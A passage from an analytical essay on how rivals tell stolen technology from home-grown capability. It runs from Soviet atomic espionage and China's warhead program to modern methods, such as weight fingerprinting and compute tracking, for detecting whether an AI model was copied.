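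The CIA had good evidence against this view. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of this purity was making uranium metal, and analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

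In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply them. They had estimated Soviet ore from prewar geological surveys, and the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western analysts did not know about. On September 29, 1949, Machle complained that the agency had based its estimates of Soviet uranium "entirely on geologic reasoning".

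Machle's explanation accounted for much of the error without involving spies. In the earlier example, country A might throw out a good count of country B's chips because B's new model seems too good. The CIA made the opposite mistake before the Soviet test. It dismissed evidence of a large industrial effort because it was sure that the Soviets lacked an essential material.

Others credited German scientists, as foreign broadcasters had done after Truman's announcement. The CIA knew a fair amount about these scientists from intercepted letters and from Germans who had returned from job interviews in the Soviet Union. Nikolaus Riehl's team was producing uranium metal near Moscow, and a group by the Black Sea, led by the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, was working on isotope separation. Riehl's work was important for producing the bomb's materials, but the Germans didn't design it. Crediting them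 had some of the same appeal as blaming spies, because it explained Soviet success without raising anyone's opinion of Soviet scientists.

Some members of Congress suspected that the United States itself had supplied the Soviet program. In December 1949 the House Committee on Un-American Activities began hearings on shipments of atomic material to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, and the hearings were still going on when Fuchs confessed (*Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union*, 1950).

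Officials also disagreed about what the Soviets could do next. In the fall of 1949 they were debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, scientists who opposed building it thought American nuclear technology was strong enough that the country could safely refrain even if the Soviet Union did not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), they called a Soviet monopoly on the weapon "intolerable" and said available information suggested the Soviet Union might be able to build one. So fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was already influential two months before Fuchs confessed.

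### From a stolen design to an imagined arsenal

Fuchs signed a confession in London on January 27, 1950. On January 31, Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* credits Fuchs's confession with prompting an all-out hydrogen bomb program. That fits Truman's second decision, in March, better than his first, in January, which followed months of debate. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether Fuchs affected the first decision but think the case definitely influenced the second.

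Between the two decisions, General Herbert Loper and General Kenneth Nichols assessed what Fuchs's spying might mean. Loper was an Army member of the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, and Nichols ran the military's atomic weapons organization. In their report, later known as the Loper memorandum, they considered the most the Soviet Union might be capable of. WordDisk's *Herbert Loper* quotes their conclusion that the Soviet stockpile and production capacity could be "equal or actually superior to our own". They added that the Soviets might develop a hydrogen bomb or might already have done so. The Joint Chiefs then asked for an all-out program, and Truman approved one on March 10.

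The memorandum was badly wrong about the stockpile. At the end of 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had about five.

Fuchs's theft did not imply that the Soviet Union had a large arsenal. A spy can carry a design out of a laboratory, but every bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium. The Soviet Union could have had hundreds of bombs only if it had started building reactors much earlier than anyone thought, or had built many more of them.

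Fuchs's confession made it easier to believe that Moscow had started its atomic program early, because he had been passing secrets since 1942. It also made undetected Soviet reactors seem more plausible, because if American and British security had missed Fuchs for seven years, American intelligence might have missed some reactors too. Discovering a hidden theft can thus raise estimates of a rival's strength, because people lose confidence in what they thought they knew about the rival.

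It was reasonable to ask for a maximum, since military planners need to know how bad things could be, but a maximum is a poor estimate of what a rival has, as the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles later showed. In 1951, congressional investigators reasoned similarly about Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian atomic program and disappeared into the Soviet bloc the previous autumn. They assumed that Moscow now had everything he knew, whether or not he had been a spy. That assumption is safe when deciding which secrets to treat as lost, but it is little help in estimating what Soviet factories could make.

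The CIA went to the opposite extreme. Steury notes that in its estimate of July 10, 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, the agency still saw no Soviet benefit from spying on the American bomb project.

The CIA's position is coherent if uranium sets the pace of a program. A stolen design may then save no time, because the designers would finish their own work before the plutonium was ready. The CIA's analysts had believed something like this before the test, but the test had just shown they were wrong about uranium. And anyone who believed spying had contributed nothing should have had a very high opinion of Soviet science, because it meant the Soviets had beaten the CIA's most probable date by nearly four years on their own.

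### Bethe's argument about the hydrogen bomb

By 1952 the United States had a promising design for a hydrogen bomb, and officials worried that the Soviets had one too. Acting defense secretary Foster wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the country could "only assume" that the Russians "may be as far along as we are", and he wanted officials to consider a larger program. This was another cautious assumption, and the memo cited no specific evidence of Soviet progress.

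Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, argued in his 1952 *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* that Fuchs could not have given the Soviets a working hydrogen bomb. He based the argument on what American scientists knew when Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946.

At the time, the physicist Edward Teller's group was planning a weapon called the Super. An atomic bomb would heat one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium nuclei there would fuse and release enough heat to make the rest fuse too. Because deuterium is hard to ignite, the designers planned to add tritium, a heavier and much rarer form of hydrogen that fuses at a lower temperature.

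Two calculations in 1950 ruined this plan. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. This mattered because, as Hirsch and Mathews explain, a reactor that produces one kilogram of tritium could instead have produced about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Then Ulam and Enrico Fermi found that the reaction probably wouldn't spread even if it started, because heat would escape from the deuterium faster than fusion could replace it.

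Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 plan had been wrong, so a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information would have "led to the same failure". In a cover letter, he added that Americans could only be happy if the Soviets had followed the plan, since they would have wasted a lot of effort on it.

In 1951, Ulam and Teller came up with the hydrogen bomb design that worked. It used the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel so that it burned much more efficiently. In the version they adopted, the compression came from the atomic bomb's radiation. Bethe thought a series of accidents had led to this idea, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course.

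Teller disagreed. He thought scientists had already described compression by radiation at a spring 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not. If so, Fuchs could have given the Soviets an important part of the later design. But Teller's own group had heard the same idea and took five more years to see how to use it, so a Soviet reader of Fuchs's notes might easily have missed its importance too.

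It also matters how long a wrong plan would mislead a competent thief. American scientists discovered the Super's main faults within months of starting serious work, and Bethe later said they could have done the calculations sooner. Soviet physicists could do such calculations too. But Russian accounts published after the Cold War partly support Bethe, because one Soviet group worked on a version of the Super for several years and gave it up only around the start of 1954.

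Those accounts also show that the Soviets did not rely on Fuchs alone. Another group, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, developed a different design that got some of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union tested that design in August 1953 and a bomb that used compression by radiation in November 1955, three years after the first American test of such a bomb. Foster's 1952 assumption was therefore too pessimistic, but Bethe's "remarkable coincidence" happened within a few years.

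Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets learned the secret from the fallout of the 1952 American test. The proportions of isotopes in the debris could have shown that the fuel had been strongly compressed. British scientists learned the key to the design this way, from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Bethe agreed and thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to use the information.

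The British case shows that a country could learn the secret from fallout, but not that the Soviet Union did. Sakharov later recalled that his colleagues collected fresh snow, hoping to analyze American debris, but that a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain. In 1952, Bethe rejected one American leak as the explanation for a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but by 1990 he favored another leak over an independent Soviet discovery.

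The test dates are some evidence of Soviet competence. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb 49 months after the first American one, with the help of an excellent stolen design. Their first hydrogen bomb to use compression by radiation came 36 months after the American one, although much of what Fuchs had told them about hydrogen bombs was misleading. If Soviet progress had depended mainly on theft, the second delay would probably have been longer. Two weapons are too few to prove this, and both times the Soviets already knew that such a bomb could work.

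### How much of the surprise came from theft

Other estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet atomic program are close to Burr's figure of a year or two. Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that Western scientists who passed secrets to Moscow, perhaps ten of them still unknown, may together have saved about two years, "according to some estimates". Nobody can test these figures, because they are judgments about how fast the Soviets would have gone without the secrets.

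Even the higher figure leaves much of the CIA's error unexplained. The Soviet test came about 46 months before mid-1953, the date the agency had thought most probable.

| | If spying saved one year | If spying saved two years |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test without spying | August 1950 | August 1951 |
| Part of the CIA's error due to spying | 12 months | 24 months |
| Part with other causes | 34 months | 22 months |

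Theft explains about a quarter to a half of the error. Most of the rest seems to have come from underrating the Soviet program, especially its uranium supply. When officials learned about Fuchs, they had good reason to give Soviet designers less credit for the first bomb, but they still had reason to think better of Soviet science and industry than they had before the test.

Hillenkoetter measured the CIA's error against a forecast of mid-1950, which made it only about ten months. By that measure, spying can account for the whole error, and an official could conclude that the CIA had judged Soviet ability correctly and that its forecast was wrong only because of the theft.

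Some Americans used the Fuchs case to preserve their low opinion of Soviet atomic competence. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* describes people who had believed that the United States had atomic secrets the Soviets could not discover on their own. The Soviet atomic test should have shaken that belief, but Fuchs's conviction gave them "an alibi which renewed their faith". The book goes too far in calling the secrets nonexistent, since Soviet spies had obtained a detailed bomb design. But it is right that stealing a design does not show that the thief could never have produced one.

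Soviet scientists were already working on a better bomb before they tested their first one in 1949. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the program, preferred to start with a copy of the American bomb because it was known to work. On September 24, 1951, the Soviet Union tested the improved design, which was much lighter than the first and about twice as powerful. Its designers had probably learned a good deal from building the copy, so the new design was not wholly independent of the theft, but they had gone beyond what the spies gave them.

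The 1949 Soviet bomb was misleading evidence about the ability of Soviet designers. People who thought the designers had invented it gave them too much credit, while people who knew it was copied could easily assume the designers had nothing better of their own.

Low opinions of Soviet science apparently also survived the 1951 test. In August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that his country had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum described by the Eisenhower Foundation, the American official Charles Norberg wrote that the announcement would naturally make people in America and abroad reconsider their assumptions about Soviet scientific and industrial capabilities. He suggested adding the subject to a government campaign to inform the public about the nuclear age.

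## Late discoveries of theft and mistaken accusations of theft

American officials learned about Klaus Fuchs five months after the Soviet test that his spying had hastened. They took eleven years to learn about a much broader Soviet effort to steal Western technology. By contrast, some American officials in the 1990s had good evidence of a theft by China but attributed more of China's progress to it than the evidence supported.

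### The Farewell papers

In 1970 the Soviet Union reorganized its scientific spying under a new KGB unit, Directorate T. The unit's officers abroad, called Line X, worked from lists of technology to obtain, supplied by Soviet government committees. *The Farewell Dossier* describes what Americans could see of this at the time. Gus Weiss, an economist who served on the National Security Council staff, published it in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

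Soviet delegations began touring American firms in 1972. About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then, three days before arriving, asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to their itinerary.

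A few officials suspected a Soviet plan to steal technology, but intelligence managers told them there was "no evidence" and that this was "not usual Soviet practice." Weiss complains that a lack of evidence did not make the suspicion false. Team B argued much the same about a Soviet submarine detector that no one had found, but Weiss had the better case, because the agencies had not been told to look for technology theft and had few if any sources on it.

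In March 1974 President Nixon barred sales of the most powerful computers to the Soviet Union, so Soviet engineers had to design such machines themselves or steal the designs. Anyone who ruled out theft had to credit later Soviet progress in computing to Soviet engineers. But Weiss cites no estimate containing this mistake, and Americans already knew that the Soviets were more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics. The larger error was misjudging how much Western work was reaching Soviet laboratories.

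The theft stayed hidden until 1981, when French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Directorate T collected, and gave him the code name Farewell. He supplied 4,000 KGB documents, and in July President Mitterrand told President Reagan about them. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and contained more than 100 leads for identifying the people those officers had recruited. They also revealed thefts of radar, computer, machine tool and semiconductor technology. Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements.

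Weiss concluded that Soviet military and civilian research relied "in large measure" on Western research. The papers may have made this dependence look greater than it was. They came from the office that handled stolen technology, so they would have contained little about work that Soviet scientists did alone. Line X could also meet a requirement by obtaining a document or a sample, even if no Soviet factory ever managed to use it. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote that the Soviets trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The theft had apparently not narrowed the gap, much as in East German electronics.

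The United States responded quickly. The CIA set up a center to study technology transfer, and the Pentagon looked for ways to tighten controls on it. After the CIA's deputy director briefed NATO governments, they expelled or otherwise neutralized about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe. In January 1983 Reagan approved NSDD 75, a directive on policy toward the Soviet Union that emphasized preventing technology loss.

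The Americans also had Line X's shopping list. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that the agency supply items on the list that would look genuine but fail later. He thought the plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything Line X had collected.

Weiss's claims about the results are the most disputed part of his account. He writes that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. His sources are a trade magazine and apparently a popular book about Reagan's strategy, and he cites no record of the damage. His claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design is based on a conversation with NASA's administrator. A column in Taipei Times (2004), by a former White House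 colleague of Weiss, went further, saying that CIA computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia, which Weiss does not mention.

The West suffered losses from the theft for eleven years, and nobody has reliably estimated their value. Suspicion continued after the theft was discovered. In 1985 Mitterrand came to believe, wrongly according to Weiss, that Vetrov had been a CIA plant meant to test him, and he fired the head of the French service.

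### Chinese tests and a document from a stranger

China ran a series of nuclear tests from 1992 to 1996, apparently to develop smaller, lighter warheads for mobile missiles. American analysts began to debate whether China had used stolen American designs. In 1995 a stranger approached the CIA outside China and handed over a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead, which Trident submarines carry.

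The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, for reasons that remain unclear. Analysts still concluded that the document contained real American design information. So the theft was known, but nobody knew how much China had taken or used.

The best-known answer came from a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which Congress had created in June 1998 to investigate American satellite launches on Chinese rockets. Committee member John Spratt recalls in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee's staff learned about the W-88 only in mid-October. The committee heard testimony on the losses at two hearings, and Spratt calls the record "much thinner" than the one on satellites.

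The committee published its report in May 1999. In the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, it concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and saved years of work. It argued that China could not have developed advanced warheads alone because it had conducted only 45 tests since 1964. The United States had conducted about 1,030, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210.

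A low test count is weak evidence of theft, because the number of tests a country needs depends on how many kinds of weapon it develops and how much it learns from each test. China had also moved fast before. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, on its sixth test and just 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The same step took the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union more than six. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, China built its hydrogen bomb without foreign help, but someone judging by test counts in 1967 would have concluded that it was stolen.

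The committee admitted that the sophistication of China's own designers was "unclear," so it could not know whether 45 tests were enough for them.

### What the other reviews concluded

The intelligence agencies had released their findings a month earlier in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). They judged that spying had "probably accelerated" China's weapons program by helping it find productive approaches and avoid less promising ones. But China had also learned from foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and the agencies said they could not determine how much each had contributed. They also saw no sign that China's collection effort had yet modernized its deployed forces.

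This answer was more honest than the committee's but less useful for forecasting, because it left open how fast China would advance if the spying stopped.

In *The Cox Committee Report*, published in December 1999, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues attacked the committee's reasoning. They found no evidence in the committee's public report linking any Chinese warhead to an American source. They wrote that China had tested a device possibly similar in principle to the W-88, but that it was probably larger and "not even remotely a copy." They also saw a tension in the committee's picture of China as backward enough to need American secrets but advanced enough to threaten the United States soon. They conceded that better evidence might be classified. Two of them had long careers at the Livermore weapons laboratory, one of those the committee had accused of poor security.

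The critics seem to have underrated China in their own way when they wrote that Chinese designs were considerably less advanced than American ones by almost every measure. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang used new Chinese-language sources and concluded that China could make smaller, lighter warheads than some had suggested. Schneider (2026) gives Zhang's figures for two warheads in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*. One, tested in 1992, weighed 210 kilograms, yielded 425 kilotons and was 80 percent as efficient as the W-88. The other, developed by 1996, weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons.

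If Zhang is right, the Cox committee was more accurate than its critics about how good Chinese warheads were becoming. The critics better understood how little anyone could prove about where the designs came from.

It is still unclear whether stolen American designs helped China build the two warheads. Zhang largely denies that espionage helped China much, while Schneider thinks the warheads could be Chinese versions of the American W-88 and W-76. No one can tell from similar weights and yields whether China copied the designs, just as no one could prove copying from the basic design of the first Soviet bomb.

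The Chinese sources have their own bias. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, notes that since the late 1990s the Chinese state has promoted its weapon scientists as models of patriotism, which gives memoirists and official historians little reason to mention spies.

China's work on the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, is similarly ambiguous. NDU Press (2015) describes how Chinese designers divided the problem into parts, solved them one at a time, and conducted five related tests between 1982 and 1984. According to the Cox committee, China had already stolen neutron bomb design information in the late 1970s. The later work suggests that the stolen information left the designers with a lot to do, though it doesn't prove that they developed the bomb independently.

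In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) argues that the belief in "grand theft" underestimates China's capacity for independent innovation. Few Americans know the Chinese program as well as he does. But he directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, when much of the alleged spying took place, so he is not a neutral judge.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

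The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, started looking for the source of the W-88 information. Its investigators compared lists of people who had worked on the warhead and people who had traveled to China or met Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 their suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos.

A search like this will usually produce a suspect, whether or not the leak came from the place being searched. W-88 information had circulated widely among laboratories, military offices and contractors. Suppose 1,000 people had access to it and the search picked out 20. Even if each of the 20 was ten times as likely to be the source as each of the others, there would be only about a 17 percent chance that the source was among them, and less than a 1 percent chance that it was any particular one of them.

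The department also asked a group of experienced weapons designers to assess the Chinese program. In September 1995 they agreed that China had obtained classified information that had helped its program, but they thought China might have made its advances on its own. They summarized their conclusions in two pages, which the FBI never received. The following month department staff briefed the FBI without any of the designers present and misstated the group's conclusions.

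The Attorney General's Review Team later found that Energy Department personnel had made "significant and material misrepresentations" to the FBI. After those misrepresentations, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong crime and did not recognize the mistake until 1999.

According to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*, prosecutors charged Lee with 59 felony counts for copying nuclear weapons information to portable tapes, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. They never charged him with spying, and he denied giving China anything. As the case collapsed, he pleaded guilty to one count of downloading sensitive material. The FBI did have reasons to investigate Lee, who had also failed to report a meeting with a senior Chinese nuclear scientist, but none of this showed that he had given China the W-88.

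The mistake harmed the investigation as well as Lee. In 1995, investigators should have begun checking the much larger group of people with access, but they didn't do so until 1999. If someone else had leaked the information, that person had about four extra years before investigators began looking. The Congressional Research Service's *China* records complaints from Congress and elsewhere that the investigation had been too narrow.

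Johnston and colleagues add that the Cox report cast suspicion on Asian-born staff at American companies. After the report's first conclusions came out in January 1999, China postponed or canceled joint work with American laboratories on verifying a nuclear test ban. Washington had approved earlier contacts in the 1980s partly to learn about a Chinese program it knew little about. Hecker recalls that visitors from Los Alamos toured China's nuclear test site in 1990. The accusation thus helped cut off one of the better ways to find out how good Chinese weapon scientists were.

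### Overrating a thief and dismissing a competent rival

Missing a theft and presuming one lead to forecasts that go wrong in opposite directions, most visibly once the stealing stops.

Suppose country A tightens its security enough that country B can no longer steal anything from it. The table lists invented values for B's own pace, as a share of A's, and the change in B's lag over the next two years for each value.

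| | A overrates a thief | A dismisses real competence |
|---|---|---|
| B's own pace, as A sees it | Equal to A's | 0.3 of A's |
| B's true pace | 0.7 of A's | 0.9 of A's |
| Change A expects | None | B falls 17 months further behind |
| What happens | B falls 7 months further behind | B falls 2 months further behind |

In the first case, A keeps preparing for a rival that is weakening. In the second, A thinks it has stopped B, but finds two years later that B has almost kept up.

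Both historical cases are imperfect examples, because Americans did not greatly overrate Soviet electronics before 1981 and China really had obtained American secrets. The economists who praised innovation at Carl Zeiss Jena without allowing for what the Stasi had stolen for it more clearly mistook the results of theft for innovation. The Cox committee made the opposite error by treating evidence of some theft as an explanation for nearly everything China had achieved.

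A mistaken accusation of theft is also harder to correct than a missed theft, which one well-placed defector can prove, as Vetrov did. No single document can prove that a rival did its own work. The rival can offer its scientists' accounts and laboratory records, but an observer who already suspects theft has little reason to trust them. Chinese AI developers now face this problem too.

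## Evidence that separates stolen from home-grown capability

Country A can gather some evidence of who built country B's model without having to trust B. If A can obtain the model, it can compare it with its own. Otherwise, A can still count B's chips and see what B releases next. The most convincing evidence requires the most access, starting with access to B's weights.

### Comparing two sets of weights

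An unaltered copy of a model is easy to recognize because its files are identical to the original's. To disguise the copy, a careful thief would train it further, remove parts of it or rearrange its weights. Researchers have therefore developed fingerprinting methods to detect signs of common origin that survive such changes.

Developers usually start training a model from random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models began from the same random numbers. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In unrelated models, the first unit might match the 3,000th, but if one model came from the other, the first unit usually matches the first, the second matches the second, and so on.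 The test turns this agreement into a p-value, the probability of seeing agreement at least that strong between independent models.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For every related pair, the p-value was too small for their software to represent. One of these models was built by training Meta's Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. In another experiment, they trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly found no relationship.

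A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units. But two sets of weights feed each unit, and the thief would have to shuffle both in the same way to keep the model working. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches units between the two models once with each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it showed no sign of excess false alarms on 141 unrelated pairs of models, and it detected the relationship even when they retrained individual parts of a copied model from scratch.

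Other methods also have very low reported error rates. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without a mistake, taking less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. Even with no false alarms in 90 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 percent. The models were also public, and a government hiding a theft might try harder to disguise its copy.

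Stolen weights should closely match the originals, while independently developed weights should not match at all. Weights preserve the kind of fine detail that the 1949 Soviet explosion destroyed, so a match is much better evidence of copying than bomb debris was. But A's and B's models will also match, without any theft between them, if both were built on the same open-weight model.

A negative result shows that B didn't reuse the weights in the tested model, but B may still have stolen them. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights. If B uses a stolen model to train a new one, the test on the new model will still come back negative.

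### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A 2025 dispute between two Chinese companies shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of test. The dispute was over whether Huawei had reused the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in a model it presented as its own. Alibaba had already published those weights, so they weren't secret.

Huawei released the model, Pangu Pro MoE, on June 30, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On July 4 a little-known group called HonestAGI posted an accusation on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the numbers vary in four kinds of weight matrix in each layer, then checked whether this variation followed the same pattern from layer to layer in both models. The correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927.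 Most other pairs of models it examined scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

They concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had expanded a smaller model into a larger one and trained it further. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese news site TMTPost, reported another clue, a leftover notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group."

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. This could reasonably explain the copyright notice,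 since a company can borrow code to run a model without borrowing the model's weights, but it doesn't explain a similarity between the weights themselves.

But the similarity HonestAGI found was weaker evidence than it looked. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the same measure to 27 pairs of models that different organizations had trained independently. Five pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen's 0.927, and the highest, a Llama 2 model and a DeepSeek model, scored 0.956. The method of Zeng et al. scored all five pairs below 0.01 and models with a shared base at nearly 1.

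Ruichong Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (August 2025) gave better evidence against Huawei. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and Pangu and Qwen share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best lined up the two models' lists for those tokens. This rotation should look random if the models are unrelated, but if one is a disguised copy of the other, it should come close to simply reordering the numbers in every list the same way.

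Zhang scores how close it is with a number *c*, which can be no larger than the number of columns, *n*. The p-value is roughly

*p* = *n*! × *e*^(−*c*²/2)

where *n*! allows for every possible reordering. For Pangu and Qwen, *c* was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, which gives a p-value of about 10^−3,222,373. The exact figure means little, because the formula assumes perfect randomness and real weights contain rounding errors. But no plausible rounding error could make so strong a match ordinary. The method found nothing significant between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two unrelated models with similar architectures.

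The test can't show which model was copied from the other, so Ruichong Zhang relied on the release dates, with Qwen coming out about nine months before Pangu. The match and the dates together make it very likely that Pangu reused Qwen's weights, as HonestAGI had claimed on much weaker evidence.

### Comparing only the answers

A is more likely to be able to query B's model than to inspect its weights. If B is running an unaltered copy of A's model, the two should give the same answers at the same rates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests for this by requesting a single token many times and recording how often each token comes up. At one setting, across 165 models, the method missed 7.3 percent of true matches and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. It also could not distinguish Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, from an open-weight Qwen model.

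Suppose A thought theft was 31 percent likely after B's jump, as in the earlier example. If the 7.3 percent error rates applied, a match would raise that probability to about 85 percent. But those rates come from comparing a model with itself or with a model picked from the whole collection. If both countries trained on much the same text, and B's honest work therefore produced a false match 30 percent of the time, a match would raise the probability only to 58 percent.

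Altered copies are harder to recognize. Zhu and colleagues found that one descendant of Llama 2 gave answers less like its parent's than two independently trained models did. Unrelated models can also sound alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different companies' models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer.

Distillation also makes a model's answers more like those of the model it learned from. In *TokenPrint* (2026), a Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek-V3 matched DeepSeek's first token 10 percentage points more often than a comparable Llama model did, although it shared no weights with DeepSeek. Similar style is therefore poor evidence of whether a developer stole weights or used distillation.

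Shared unusual errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two good models will often give the same correct answer, but there are many ways to be wrong, so they are less likely to make the same odd mistake independently. Shared rare abilities can also be evidence. Zhang recounts how people traced Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM partly because Llama3-V could read ancient oracle bone inscriptions.

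A developer can also plant such evidence in advance by training its model to answer a meaningless question with a random code. If the code has six characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, another model has about a 1 in 17 million chance of producing it by luck. A model distilled from the original's answers probably wouldn't learn the code unless someone had asked the original that question. A stolen copy would give the code at first but might stop after further training, and a model trained on stolen training data could also learn it.

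A model identifying itself as another company's is the least useful evidence of this kind. A stolen model might do this, but a careful thief would probably prevent it with a little extra training. An honest developer's model might also do it because its training data included conversations with a famous chatbot.

All three kinds of evidence are weaker now that the web contains a great deal of AI output in forum posts, articles and code. When B collects web pages for training, it also collects examples of A's style, some of A's repeated mistakes and many sentences in which A's model introduces itself. B's model can then resemble A's even if B never copied the weights of A's model or sent it a question.

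A can partly correct for the effect of shared web data by comparing its model with those of several other developers who used the same data. If B's model is no closer to A's than theirs are, the resemblance probably comes from that data. A's unreleased models offer a better test, because the web contains almost none of their answers. If B's model shares peculiar errors with one of them, public text is a poor explanation.

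A could also check the rival's model for traces of the order in which A's own training data was used. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this tendency to test whether a model, or a piece of text, is independent of a developer's own model. A rival that collected the same web pages would be very unlikely to train on them in the same random order by chance. But the test can require many tokens from the suspect model, and A would have to disclose at least part of its training order to convince outsiders.

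### Counting chips from outside

If A can't query B's model at all, it can check whether B had the compute to train it. If B stole the model, it would have enough chips to run it but perhaps not enough to have trained it. If B developed the model itself, it should have a training site of about the right size.

Investigators can start with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some stage. Data centers need other specialized equipment too, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking what the suppliers of that equipment have sold. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and power lines and detect waste heat.

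Records of who owns AI chips and where they are located are far from complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the data centers for only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the world total. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

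That leaves room for a serious training program. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model with 10^26 operations in three months would take about 32,000 chips and more than 30 megawatts. Satellites should detect a single site of that size, but a site with 10,000 chips could do the same training in under ten months, and B could also divide the work among several small sites. B might not need to build anything new. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, and notes that around 500 data centers already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

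A must also know how much compute the model required. Outsiders overestimated this for Anthropic's models by a factor of about four in at least one case. If A makes a similar mistake, B will seem to lack the chips for a model it did train. Even with accurate figures, A can't distinguish theft from better methods or distillation.

### Papers, people and the next release

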